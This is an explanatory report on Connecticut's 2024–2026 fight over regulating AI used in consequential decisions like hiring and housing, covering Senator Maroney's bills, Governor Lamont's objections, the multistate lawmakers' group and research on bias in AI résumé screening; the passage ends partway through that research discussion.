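# How James Maroney and his supporters answered Ned Lamont's opposition to Connecticut's AI bills

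## The 2024 bill and Lamont's objections to it

From 2024 to 2026, Connecticut's legislature debated whether to regulate private companies that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or accept as a tenant. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator, wrote the main bills. Opposition from Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, stopped them two years in a row before the two sides agreed on a narrower law in 2026. The dispute was largely among Democrats, who controlled both chambers throughout.

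Maroney represents Milford and is Senate chair of the General Law Committee. He came to AI from data privacy, having led the multi-year effort behind the state's Data Privacy Act of 2022 (Connecticut Business and Industry Association, a business lobby, *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House*, 2024). He drafted his 2024 bill with help from an informal group of dozens of legislators in other states (Bloomberg Law, *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI*, 2024). He had the backing of Martin Looney of New Haven, the president pro tempore, who holds the Senate's top post, and Bob Duff of Norwalk, the majority leader. They numbered the bill 2 to mark it as a priority of the Democratic caucus (Connecticut Public, *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections*, 2024). Matt Ritter of Hartford, also a Democrat, has been Speaker of the House since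 2021. Insurance Journal (2024), reporting Lamont's worries about the bill, noted that he was a cable television entrepreneur before he became governor.

Lamont had already signed one of Maroney's AI bills in 2023. It covered the state government's own use of AI and, CT Mirror reported, "sailed through" both chambers. The law requires the executive and judicial branches to list their AI systems every year, publish policies on how they buy and use them, and assess the likely impact of a new system before switching it on, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), by the Connecticut General Assembly's research office. It also set up a working group of legislators, industry representatives, scientists and academics to recommend next steps. The group agreed on job training and on measures against deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of real or invented people), but CBIA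 noted that it did not agree on rules for private companies. Maroney still put such rules in the opening sections of his next bill, and his dispute with Lamont was over those sections.

### How a bill becomes law, and how a Speaker can stop one

A Connecticut bill goes first to committee and then to the House or Senate calendar, where it waits to be called for debate and a vote. If it passes, it goes to the other chamber and waits for a vote there. The Speaker decides when the House votes on legislation, according to Ballotpedia's *Matthew Ritter*. Time is short in even-numbered years, when the session runs only from February to May. The 2024 session ended at midnight on May 8, and any bill still on the calendar then died.

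Once both chambers have passed the same text, the governor can sign it, veto it or do nothing. According to Connecticut House Democrats' *How A Bill Becomes A Law In Connecticut*, a bill the governor neither signs nor vetoes becomes law after 5 days if the legislature is in session, or 15 days after it adjourns. A vetoed bill can still become law if two-thirds of the elected members of each chamber pass it again, which takes 24 of the 36 senators and 101 of the 151 representatives.

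Once a bill reaches the governor's desk, he can stop it only with a public veto, and vetoing this one would have meant rejecting a priority of his own party's Senate leaders. The bill would never reach Lamont if House Speaker Ritter didn't call a vote. Connecticut Public explained why that was convenient for Lamont, who generally disliked even threatening vetoes. Ritter had told Maroney that he was unlikely to call the bill unless it met the administration's concerns. But after the Senate passed it, Ritter was unwilling to take the blame without a commitment from the governor's side: "They're gonna have to say, 'We would veto the bill.'" Lamont said so in May, and the bill died without a House vote.

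### What the bill covered

The 2024 bill was Senate Bill 2 (SB 2 of 2024). The version that came out of committee imposed its main duties from July 1, 2025. The version the Senate passed on April 24 delayed them to February 1, 2026, and changed several definitions.

The bill focused mainly on algorithmic discrimination, which is roughly unlawful unequal treatment of a legally protected group, or an unlawful unequal effect on it, that results from the use of an AI system. The committee version, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defines the term more technically as any condition in which an AI system "materially increases the risk" of unjustified differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a protected trait. These traits include race, age, sex, religion, disability, veteran status and limited English. Because the definition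 includes "impact", it covers software that turns away far more older applicants than younger ones, even if nobody intended that. The word "unjustified" allows a company to defend the difference. The definition also exempts a company that runs a system solely to test it for bias or to widen a pool of applicants.

The duties applied only where AI affected a consequential decision, meaning one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person. These included decisions about jobs, loans, schooling, health care, insurance, housing and parts of criminal justice. A system was "high-risk" if it made such decisions or weighed heavily enough in them. The sponsors kept revising how much weight was enough. The committee version used "controlling factor", which it left undefined, and covered only systems built and marketed, or deliberately altered, for such decisions. The Senate's version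 used "substantial factor", which meant anything that assists in a decision and can change its outcome, according to *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024), a summary for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Coverage under that version also depended on what a system does in use. An employer who asked a general chatbot to rank résumés could therefore have fallen under the law, even though the chatbot's maker never sold it as a hiring tool.

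The bill divided responsibility between companies that build or substantially modify an AI system (developers) and companies that use one to make decisions about people (deployers). Both had to take "reasonable care" to shield consumers from any risk of algorithmic discrimination that they knew about or could reasonably have foreseen. Their other duties differed because developers know how a system works and deployers know how they are using it.

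### One rental application

Suppose a Hartford property company with 200 employees buys tenant-screening software from an outside vendor. The software scores a woman's apartment application based on her credit and rental history, and a leasing manager rejects her after seeing the score. Housing is on the bill's list of consequential decisions. The manager made the final choice, but the score helped the manager decide and could have changed the result, so the software is high-risk under the Senate's version. The vendor is the developer and the property company is the deployer.

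Most of the required work comes before the woman applies. The vendor has to give the landlord documents explaining what the software is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, where it might be biased and what the vendor did about that. The vendor also has to publish a summary of its high-risk products and how it manages the risk of discrimination. The committee's version of the bill let the vendor withhold trade secrets.

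The landlord must have a risk management policy that names the staff and procedures for catching discrimination. It must also complete an impact assessment, a written review of the software's purpose, data, performance, discrimination risks and safeguards. According to Rice, the assessment is due once a year and again after any intentional and substantial modification, and the landlord must keep the records for at least three years. The landlord needs the vendor's documents to complete the assessment because it cannot see inside the software. The landlord must also post a public statement about the high-risk systems it uses.

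When the woman applies, the landlord has to tell her that software will play a part in the decision, and describe its purpose. After the rejection it owes her more:

- an explanation of the principal reason, the data behind it and where the data came from
- a chance to correct wrong personal data, such as an eviction that belongs to someone with the same name
- an appeal, with review by a human being if that is technically feasible

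Only the attorney general could have enforced the bill, so a person who suspected discrimination could not have sued under it. Until June 30, 2026, a company would have had 60 days to fix an alleged violation. A vendor or landlord that had carried out its duties under the bill would also have had a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume it had been careful unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The presumption would not have protected it from the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, which enforces the older discrimination laws.

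The bill regulated how companies prepared and what they disclosed much more than results. It did not ban screening software or make vendors seek the state's approval before selling it. A landlord who kept good paperwork but used a biased product would have started any case under the bill with an advantage. Companies' costs would have come mainly from the paperwork, and critics focused their objections on it.

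The size of that cost for small firms was disputed. The Senate's version had an exception for deployers that had fewer than 50 full-time employees and did not train the system on their own data. Rice read it as lifting the impact assessment and the risk program while leaving the duty of care and the notices in place. The business group CBIA, in *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024), read it as a wider exemption but argued that few firms could use it. It gave the example of a small employer with off-the-shelf hiring software, which CBIA said would need tuning with the employer's own data. Because the bill never defined "training", CBIA reasoned, the employer would probably lose the exception and have to offer every applicant it rejected an explanation and an appeal. CBIA opposed the bill and had an interest in the harshest reading, but its complaint about the missing definition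 was fair.

The rest of the bill was much less controversial. It would have criminalized spreading sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, or deceptive AI-made media likely to hurt a candidate in an election. Developers would have had to mark AI-generated content so that people could detect it. The state would have added AI to its workforce training and opened an online "Citizens AI Academy", and its economic development department would have set up computing services for businesses and researchers.

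### Lamont's objections

Lamont objected to only part of this. Fortune reported that he supported a smaller bill against election deepfakes and AI-made pornography. He objected to the duties on private companies because of their timing, their effect on the state's economy, and doubts about whether the state was the right level of government to impose them. The argument that existing discrimination law was enough became prominent only in 2025.

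On timing, his office said that AI was "a fast moving space" and that the state needed to "do this right" without stymying innovation. In remarks quoted in Government Technology's *Conn. Lawmaker Leads Large-Scale Talks on AI Regulations*, Lamont said he did not want Connecticut to curb the technology before anyone fully knew what it could become. The bill's history gave these objections some support. Within weeks, the definition of "consequential decision" changed several times, the test for a high-risk system went from "controlling" to "substantial" factor, and the start date was pushed back seven months. Lamont complained that legislators wanted to push the bill through in days after two weeks of intense rewriting. A landlord or software vendor who tried to work out its obligations in early April would have had to start again by the end of the month. The working group that had studied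 the question longest had also not agreed on private-sector rules.

Lamont objected to states regulating AI separately because software crosses state lines. A vendor that sells tenant screening in every state could face different document and notice requirements in each, which Lamont and the industry called a patchwork. "I'm just not convinced that you want 50 states each doing their own thing," he said in an interview that Fortune quoted, and he did not want Connecticut to go first. He preferred federal rules, but if Washington would not act, he wanted the governors to move together: "You should have us do this as a collective." CT Mirror described him as skeptical that a small state should play an outsized part in shaping a technology. Sage Lazzaro, who wrote Fortune's account, regarded technology executives' warnings about innovation as mostly self-interested, but she granted that state-by-state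 compliance would burden companies and that state laws fit poorly with technology that crosses borders.

Lamont objected to one state acting alone, so his position left room for state law. But it was unclear how a group of states could form if each one waited for the others. As a possible solution, business leaders proposed that the rules take effect only once a critical mass of surrounding states had adopted similar ones, CBIA reported. SB 2 of 2024 contained no such trigger, and no other state in the Northeast had proposed a comparable bill at that time.

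Lamont's bluntest objection was economic. In the interview that Fortune quoted, he said AI startups would settle outside Connecticut if the rules were too burdensome: "They'll be in Georgia or Texas." His Department of Economic and Community Development had opposed the bill at a public hearing, warning that some of its rules could hinder early-stage businesses. The worry is serious for a state that was trying to build up a technology sector. Unlike an established company with compliance staff, a startup of six people has to take someone off product work to complete an impact assessment.

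The number of founders who would have left is harder to estimate. The bill applied to anyone "doing business in this state", so a vendor in Texas that sold screening software to the Hartford landlord would have owed the landlord the same documents as a vendor in Stamford. Moving away would have saved a company little unless it also gave up its Connecticut customers. Lamont's argument is stronger as a claim about reputation, because founders choosing where to settle may avoid a state known for being first to regulate them, whatever the statute would cost them. That claim is also a prediction about companies that mostly did not exist yet, and nobody in 2024 could test it.

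## 2024: the Senate vote and the support from other states

Maroney started organizing legislators across state lines about a year before Lamont objected to Connecticut acting alone. While drafting Connecticut's privacy act, he compared notes with Robert Rodriguez, a Democratic state senator who was working on Colorado's. He concluded that legislators who stay in their own "state silo" don't learn what other states are doing, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP, 2023). He told Pluribus News that lawmakers had also heard "loud and clear" that the technology industry disliked a patchwork of state laws (*Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*).

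In August 2023, at a national summit of state legislators in Indianapolis, Maroney helped launch an effort to write bills with "unified language", according to Axios' *State lawmakers want tougher regulation of AI technology* (2023). The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group first met on September 14. Pluribus News (2023) put its membership at more than 60 legislators from nearly 30 states. By the IAPP conference that fall, Maroney was describing a looser goal. He hoped states would align their definitions so that companies could comply more easily, and he warned that members "may not always agree" on what was best for their constituents.

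### The April 18 news conference

On April 17, 2024, the Senate amended SB 2 of 2024 and sent it to the Judiciary Committee. The amendment removed a provision that would have let individuals bring complaints to the state's human rights commission. CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) described that provision as in effect a back-door right to sue. Companies would still have had to notify the attorney general of discrimination they had found, but no longer of discrimination that was reasonably likely. CBIA welcomed the change in enforcement but noted the general framework was intact.

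The next day Maroney held an online news conference with legislators from five other states. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers call out tech industry lobbying on AI regulation* described it as a rare case of lawmakers publicly criticizing lobbyists. Maroney said lobbyists had obtained the link, and they filled the virtual room. Todd Jones, a Republican representative from Georgia, was due to speak but could not get in. The Associated Press's *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) lists Georgia among the states in the group but does not name Jones as a speaker.

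Maroney complained that a lobbyist for the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a trade group, had emailed him a proposed rewrite of his bill that kept only the section on election deepfakes. He said asking a sponsor to "delete sections one to 18 of a bill" was not good faith. CTA was also running advertisements in Connecticut against the bill and, like Lamont, arguing for one set of national rules.

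The other speakers had similar stories. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative from Texas, said he was "incredibly dismayed" that companies that had told him in 2023 they wanted state regulation were now fighting it. He argued that the bills would protect companies that behaved well and punish those that did not. Michelle Maldonado, a Democratic delegate from Virginia, had sponsored an AI bill earlier that year and advised lobbyists to stop asking for exemptions for their own industries. Rodriguez, by then Colorado's Senate majority leader, joked that people greet every bill as if it would end the world. Shelley Hughes, a Republican state senator from Alaska, argued that state legislatures are nimbler than Congress and that companies would be worse off if a lack of rules allowed things "to go awry". She added that a law is "not in stone" and legislators can adjust it later.

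These were replies to industry lobbying, and no letter or public statement from the out-of-state lawmakers to Lamont has surfaced. They answered his patchwork objection indirectly, by stressing that they were working together to avoid inconsistent rules. Hughes's remarks bear on his wish to wait, since acting early is less risky than it looks if Congress is slow and a state can amend its law. But her point about amendment weakens the answer to the patchwork objection, because states that start with matching laws and then amend them separately will end up with different ones.

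### Duff, Looney and the failed compromise

On Monday, April 22, the Senate's leaders held their own event in Hartford, before the Judiciary Committee approved the bill 29-6. Duff compared AI with the early internet. He said government left the internet alone in the 1990s to protect a young industry, and consumers later had problems including data privacy, social media and deepfake pornography. "Our job here is not to repeat the sins of the past," he said, as quoted in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senate Democrats, Business Leaders, Students Advocate For Senate Bill 2’s Advances* (2024). He also gave sales tax as an example. Congress feared that taxing online purchases would stifle commerce and did not fully foresee how untaxed sales would affect physical shops, according to ArcaMax's *Connecticut Senate approves bill to regulate artificial intelligence and criminalize 'deepfake' pornography*,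 a reprint of a Hartford Courant story.

Maroney made the same comparison with social media two days later. He said "We can't wait to act" in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024) and blamed light regulation over the previous 15 years for some of the harm.

The comparison with social media is a good answer to Lamont's wish to wait until people know what AI can become. By the time legislators understood what social media had become, its companies were large and hard to regulate. The comparison fits the bill less well, because most of the harms Duff listed involve privacy or content, while the disputed sections dealt with discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The hands-off policy he described was also largely federal, so its failure is as much a reason for Congress to act as for Connecticut.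 Lamont could also reply that American internet companies grew enormously under light rules, and that he wanted the same for AI startups in his state.

Looney said regulation is important wherever there is "a broad benefit or threat to the public", and that AI presented both. The right algorithm with the right data could lead to the best medical treatment, he said, but there were also "nightmare sides". Lamont, who preferred federal rules, could have agreed, because this is a reason for some government to regulate AI but not specifically for a state to do it.

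Senator Norm Needleman described calling to ask why his credit score was so low. The person on the phone told him "the algorithm is my supervisor" and that nobody else could fix it. His story, which did not involve race or age, illustrated the bill's requirements for an explanation and an appeal. Those requirements would have helped people whether or not they belonged to a protected group.

Matthew Wallace, chief executive of the company VRSIM, contradicted Lamont's economic argument most directly. He said that businesses like his wanted to know what the rules were and that regulation "will foster growth, not impede it". One executive's view is weak evidence about a whole sector, but Connecticut Public reported that Microsoft and IBM also backed the bill, and Maroney said that Google had moved from opposed to neutral. Lamont, however, was worried about small companies rather than large ones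 like these.

On the same Monday, Lamont was not satisfied with a compromise Maroney had offered. Maroney had narrowed the first seven sections, which held most of the duties on private companies. The final Senate text had a later start date and a new exception for small employers, but it kept the duty of care, the impact assessments and the notices. Those were the core of the bill, so it is hard to see how Maroney could have won Lamont over without abandoning its main purpose.

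### The Senate vote

The Senate's leaders brought the bill to a vote anyway on Wednesday, April 24. Connecticut Public called the vote a surprise and "an unusually public break" with the governor. After more than four hours of debate, the bill passed 24-12, with every Democrat in favor and every Republican against. That was exactly the two-thirds needed to override a veto in the Senate, though an override would also have needed two-thirds of the House.

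Saud Anwar, a Democrat and a physician, said that insurers already relied on algorithms that rejected medical claims within a second of receiving them. "We are already too late," he said. "Bad things are already happening." He said failing to pass a bill would be "malpractice" by the legislature. Gary Winfield, the Democratic co-chair of the Judiciary Committee, said that AI "picks up on" the biases already built into society.

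Republicans replied that the bill was premature. Stephen Harding, their leader in the Senate, feared "unintended consequences" and felt that the majority was rushing members into a vote on the session's most complicated bill. Tony Hwang, who had served on the state task force that studied AI, said he wanted to support the bill but was not "really sure what we're doing". He worried that a mistake could drive companies out of the state and thought it was dangerous to give an elected attorney general so much power. John Kissel told colleagues that "we're just talking about computer programs" and called on Lamont to veto the bill.

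Republican opposition hardened during the spring. In March, the General Law Committee had unanimously approved an earlier version of the bill. Committee members can vote to keep a bill alive while they work on it, so the vote is weak evidence that Republicans liked the text. But it does suggest that they objected to this bill at this time and not to all regulation of AI.

Anwar argued that people were already being hurt, and Harding argued that the text was not ready. They could both be right. Anwar's example doesn't fit the bill's main purpose especially well, because an insurer that rejects everyone's claims in a second may be careless without discriminating against any group. Under the bill, a patient whose claim was rejected this way would have benefited mainly from the explanation and the appeal.

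Looney accepted that the text was imperfect and told the Senate that "there will be refinements". Maroney presented the vote as part of a wider effort among states, saying in an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2024) that even if the bill did not become law that year, "we worked together as states."

Some of the bill's supporters thought it was too weak. In *Connecticut’s landmark Artificial Intelligence bill clears the Senate*, Consumer Reports thanked Maroney but asked for independent impact assessments, instead of ones companies run on themselves, and for tighter limits on what companies could withhold as confidential. The group also doubted that attorneys general, who already have many laws to enforce, would bring enough cases to deter violations. Maroney, who was also answering critics who thought the bill would drive companies away, had complained on April 18 about articles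 accusing him and Capriglione of peddling bills that industry had written.

### The veto threat

Ritter called Maroney "a tremendous legislator", said this made the disagreement over the bill harder, and added, "We're stuck between him and the governor." On April 30 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, wrote to Ritter urging the House not to take up the bill that term (*U S Chamber Letter to Speaker Ritter on SB 2*, 2024).

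A week later Lamont made the explicit veto threat that Ritter had demanded. According to CBIA, the Connecticut Post reported on May 7 that he would veto the bill if it reached him. Maroney said the same day that the bill would not advance. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bill Targeting Private Sector Stalls in Connecticut House* (2024) attributed the bill's failure to a standoff between Ritter and Lamont. The session ended the following night without a House vote.

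"It's disappointing Connecticut is losing its chance to lead in the AI space," Maroney said in a second Associated Press report in Newsday (2024). Lamont, however, had said he did not want to lead alone. Maroney told Pluribus News that he would return in 2025 with a "better bill" and a "bigger coalition" (*Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov’s veto threat*).

### Colorado passes a similar law

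On May 17, nine days after Connecticut's session ended, Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a bill that Rodriguez had sponsored. It covered many of the same decisions as Connecticut's bill and required developers and deployers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, the same date as the main duties in Connecticut's Senate version. Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun (2024) that Connecticut's bill had influenced his. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, traced Colorado's law to model legislation from Workday, a human resources software company. Workday said it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut but not in Colorado.

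Polis shared Lamont's main worry. In a letter to legislators reported by Denver7, he wrote that regulating AI "in a patchwork across the country" could hold back innovation, and he wanted the federal government to "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens". He signed the bill because its late start date left time to improve it. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, which criticized the law, said his statement read more like a veto notice.

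Lamont and Polis, both Democratic governors, therefore made opposite choices in the same month, despite having the same concern about nearly the same bill. Connecticut's bill also had a delayed start, so Lamont could have signed it and asked for changes. But legislators would then have had to fix the law before it took effect. Colorado's legislators worked on revisions for two years and replaced their law in 2026, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. That supports Lamont's view that the rules were not ready, although Polis was also right that legislators could rework them after he signed.

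Colorado's law removed one of Lamont's objections, because Connecticut could no longer be first. His objection to states acting separately remained.

### The working group and its open letter

Maroney came closest to answering that objection directly in late 2024. He told Government Technology that lawmakers from all but three states had joined his group and were meeting twice a month to look for "a common framework". He said they hoped more than a dozen states would pass bills in 2025. A spokeswoman for Lamont replied that the governor's position had not changed.

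By then the group had more than 200 lawmakers. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), which gets most of its money from the private sector, ran the meetings, and Maroney chaired a steering committee that included Republicans from Alaska, Florida and Texas. Some sessions featured outside experts, while others were only for lawmakers and their staff so that they could talk candidly. FPF wrote in its question-and-answer page, *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, that the group "does not aim to advance specific policies, frameworks, or proposals". Members could write model bills, but membership did not mean endorsing another member's bill. This differed greatly from the "unified language" of August 2023.

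On December 12, 2024, members of the group published an open letter through IAPP. Sixty-two lawmakers from 32 states signed it, including Maroney, Looney and Duff. They did not mention Lamont or Connecticut's failed bill. Like Duff in April, they cited social media as a warning, pointing out that Congress had last passed a major data privacy law in 1998. They expected Congress to do nothing about AI either, and argued that people would be slow to adopt AI they did not trust.

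The signers agreed on three principles:

- AI policy should rest on strong consumer privacy laws.
- People have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about them.
- Humans should be able to oversee systems that make important decisions or manage critical infrastructure.

The list omits the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments, the parts of SB 2 of 2024 that companies fought hardest. The signers cited Colorado's law only as one example of what states had done in 2024, and they repeated that nobody in the group was endorsing anyone else's model bill. The letter is good evidence that legislators in both parties wanted states to act, but much weaker evidence that they wanted Maroney's bill.

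The differences became public on January 27, 2025, when the group took comments on two drafts. One was a framework based on legislation by Maroney and Rodriguez. The other was Capriglione's Texas bill, which Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate Dems make AI bill a 2025 priority* (2024) had described as a possible model for Republican-led states. According to the program in Future of Privacy Forum's *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group* (2025), lawmakers asked speakers from companies, labor and consumer groups to compare the two.

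A month later, on February 25, the group lost its organizer when FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, announced that FPF would stop supporting it. In a statement that Future of Privacy Forum (2024) added to its original announcement, he wrote that opponents of state AI laws had been making false claims about FPF. He denied that FPF was partisan, that it wanted to import European-style regulation, or that federal grants had paid for its work with the group. He said FPF was withdrawing so that misperceptions about the group would not damage FPF's reputation for neutrality.

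Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the U.S. Senate's commerce committee, suspected another motive. In a letter that April, he asked whether FPF had quit because of President Trump's order to end federal grants related to "equity" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). Cruz offered no direct evidence of a link, and his letter came too late to have caused the withdrawal.

### Whether cooperation answers the patchwork objection

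Maroney and Lamont were closer on the need for a federal standard than their public dispute suggests. Polonetsky (2025), who had watched the group's discussions, wrote in *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation* that its members generally recognized a federal standard as the best way to deal with most concerns about AI, but felt obliged to act because no federal bill was in sight. They disagreed with Lamont about what to do in the meantime.

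The three sponsors met twice a month, but how much their cooperation helped companies would depend on how closely their laws matched. If Connecticut and Colorado defined a high-risk system in the same way and required the same documents, a vendor selling the same tenant-screening software in Hartford, Denver and Dallas could do most of its compliance work for those two states once. Capriglione's draft, which Polonetsky described as covering a broader range of technologies and harms, would have required a separate legal review for Dallas.

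Lamont had also asked for joint action by governors, which the group could not provide because its steering committee had no governors on it. Legislators can agree on definitions, but they cannot promise that their chambers will pass a bill or that a governor will sign it. The open letter had signers from all six New England states and New York, the neighbors that matter most to a Connecticut employer. New Hampshire and Rhode Island had one signer each.

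Lamont's veto threat did not bring a common standard any closer. In early May 2024, Connecticut and Colorado were considering nearly identical bills in the same week. If both had become law, companies would have faced largely the same rules in two states, and a third state would have had an obvious text to copy. Instead, only Colorado's bill became law. Lamont could reply that two states are not a national standard and that Texas was already taking a different approach.

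The regional trigger that business leaders had proposed would have tested both positions. It would have let Lamont sign a bill without putting Connecticut ahead of its neighbors, but Maroney would have had to show that the allies in other states who had signed letters could also pass laws.

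## Early 2025: the dispute over discrimination and existing law

In 2024 Lamont had mostly asked legislators to wait. In February 2025 he offered his own bill, SB 1249, and put more weight on the argument that Connecticut's discrimination laws already applied to AI, so the state did not need the new duties Maroney wanted to place on companies. Lamont's and Maroney's bills both went to the General Law Committee, which Maroney co-chaired.

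### Lamont's bill

Most of SB 1249 concerned economic development. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Addressing Innovations in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would have required the state to publish government data useful for building AI and to plan a regulatory sandbox, a program that lets companies test products with some rules relaxed. Connecticut Innovations, the state's venture investment arm, could have contributed up to $50 million to a fund for AI and quantum technology companies.

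One section would have prevented a company facing a civil or administrative claim, including a discrimination complaint, from defending itself by saying that an AI system committed the act or helped with it. Lamont said in testimony that this would close "any potential loopholes" (Miller, 2025, *Tech industry, governor oppose Connecticut AI bias proposal despite changes*). The section created no new kind of claim and did not require companies to test their software or disclose its use.

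It also had an exception for companies that let people interact with a generative AI system, such as a chatbot, and clearly disclosed that it was not human. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis SB 1249* (2025) interpreted this to mean that AI could be a defense in those cases. An employer that interviewed applicants through a clearly labeled chatbot might therefore have gained a new argument.

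### O'Keefe's case at the February 26 hearing

The committee heard SB 2 of 2025 on February 26. Daniel O'Keefe, Lamont's chief innovation officer and commissioner of economic and community development, testified by video from a trade mission to India. He had been a technology investor before joining the administration.

"We're too early here," he said, according to CT Mirror. Connecticut has 1% of the US population, and he did not see why it should be the first state in its region to regulate AI and the second in the country, after Colorado. He predicted a "chilling effect", in which entrepreneurs would conclude that they could not take risks in Connecticut. *Business, industry groups raise concerns about CT’s efforts to regulate artificial intelligence* (Krechevsky, 2025) quotes his written testimony, in which he added that state law already dealt with fraud and discrimination and that legislators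 should build on it. He opposed only the first ten sections of the bill and supported the aims of the other 17, which mostly covered training, research and business development.

The population argument is strongest if Connecticut's rules differ from everyone else's, because a software vendor may give up a small market rather than write separate documents for it. Maroney had promised to stay close to Colorado's law, according to MultiState's *The Return of Connecticut's SB 2* (2025). But his new bill also put duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which Colorado's law did not, and on "integrators", companies that build someone else's AI into their own products. Rice, of the Future of Privacy Forum, testified that the bill would be one of the most extensive AI laws in the country, according to the committee's summary in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report*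 (2025).

O'Keefe's historical evidence was less relevant because he described past attempts to ban technologies and the economic damage that followed, while SB 2 of 2025 did not ban AI from making decisions about people. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, addressed the bill's burden more directly by estimating that compliance would cost about $224 million in Connecticut.

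### The replies from Looney and Lemar

Looney answered Lamont's earlier preference for federal rules by saying that President Trump's election had made federal action "impossible for the next four years" and left the matter to the states. CT Mirror reported that O'Keefe did not disagree. O'Keefe held that, without Congress, Connecticut should act together with other states in its region.

Looney's remark gave Connecticut a reason not to wait for Washington, but it did not explain why the state should act before its neighbors. Maroney pointed out that Rhode Island, New York and Massachusetts were considering bills, and that Virginia's legislature had passed one, though the governor had not signed it. Speaker Ritter was not persuaded. "Colorado's not enough," he said outside the hearing room. Polis was already seeking changes to Colorado's law. Even if Congress did not regulate AI itself, it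 might stop states from doing so, since Republicans in the US House proposed a ban on state AI laws that spring.

Roland Lemar, the New Haven Democrat who chaired the committee with Maroney, disputed the claim that it was too early to regulate AI. He told O'Keefe that some academic research favors regulating at the start of an industrial revolution, before the new industry becomes entrenched. O'Keefe did not respond. Like Duff's 2024 comparison with social media, this is a reason to regulate early, but it is not evidence that a particular set of rules is ready.

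### The hospitals' objection

Hospitals wanted to be left out of the bill. In *SB 2, An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Connecticut Hospital Association said the bill reached "practically every use of AI in healthcare". It listed uses it thought were at risk, including flagging possible cancers on scans, predicting which patients would miss appointments, and simulating patients for medical students. The association had supported SB 1249 twelve days earlier.

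The list overstates the bill's reach. In medicine, only providing or denying care counted as a consequential decision, and simulating a patient does neither. Scans and scheduling are harder cases, because software that predicts missed appointments can affect who gets seen. One of the better examples of bias also came from health care. Consumer Reports (2025) cited a widely used algorithm that was supposed to find the sickest patients but actually predicted who would spend the most on care. Independent researchers found it biased against Black patients.

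The hospitals had a better case about the drafting. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025) says the committee's version exempted some AI recommendations that a health care provider had to approve, but only if they were not high-risk. Most of the duties that worried hospitals applied only to high-risk systems, so the exemption helped them little. Rocco Orlando of Hartford HealthCare, a hospital system, suggested a narrower alternative, in which the bill would require hospitals to inventory, monitor and assess their own AI and exempt those that did so from its other requirements.

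### Maroney's evidence

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, told the committee that the bill targeted hypothetical harms. "We are looking at actual harms," Maroney replied, citing housing discrimination by AI tools. He gave more examples in a February interview and around the Senate's vote in May.

One of Maroney's examples was a hiring tool that Amazon developed in 2014 and later abandoned. He said in Connecticut Public's *Will Connecticut finally regulate artificial intelligence?* that the software learned to prefer men because most of the company's technologists were men. The example illustrates well how software can discriminate without anyone intending it. But it involved one company's tool, more than a decade earlier, and does not show that anyone in Connecticut lost a job because of AI. It also fits Lamont's argument in one respect, since rejecting women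 for their sex was already illegal.

Maroney also argued that AI was widely used. In February he said that 50% to 70% of large landlords used it to screen tenants, depending on the survey. In May he said more than half did, and that 8 in 10 companies used AI to help make employment decisions, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. He did not present these as Connecticut figures. They measure use, not discrimination, and "help make" could cover anything from scheduling interviews to rejecting people. But if they are roughly right for Connecticut, they weaken O'Keefe's claim that it was too early to regulate and suggest that the early period Lemar had in mind was mostly over.

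His most direct evidence of bias was a University of Washington study, which he said had found a strong preference for white-sounding and male names in AI résumé screening. The study, by Wilson and Caliskan (2024), was a name-substitution audit, in which researchers change the name on a résumé and compare how the software treats each version. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a later paper on AI hiring systems, the study tested retrieval-based screening, in which software ranks résumés by how well they match a job description. Because the qualifications stay the same, a difference in ranking is good evidence that the name affected the result. The study does not show which employers use similar software, how much weight they give its rankings or how many applicants they wrongly reject.

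Later research complicates Maroney's description. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan ran 24,024 paired job applications through each of 14 large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They found that bias had reversed direction between older and newer models. Only one of the 14 favored White-coded names, and it also favored men's names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) similarly describes a preference for women as widespread in current models.

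Newer models may still be unfair to some groups that older ones disadvantaged. One large experiment, summarized in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that models gave higher scores to women's names but lower scores to Black men's names when qualifications were comparable. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports one possible explanation, that developers corrected the obvious gender bias but left stereotypes about combinations of race and gender in place. The measurements are also sensitive to other factors. Another audit found that the order in which a model sees two candidates, and how often it rates them equal, can matter about as much as race or gender.

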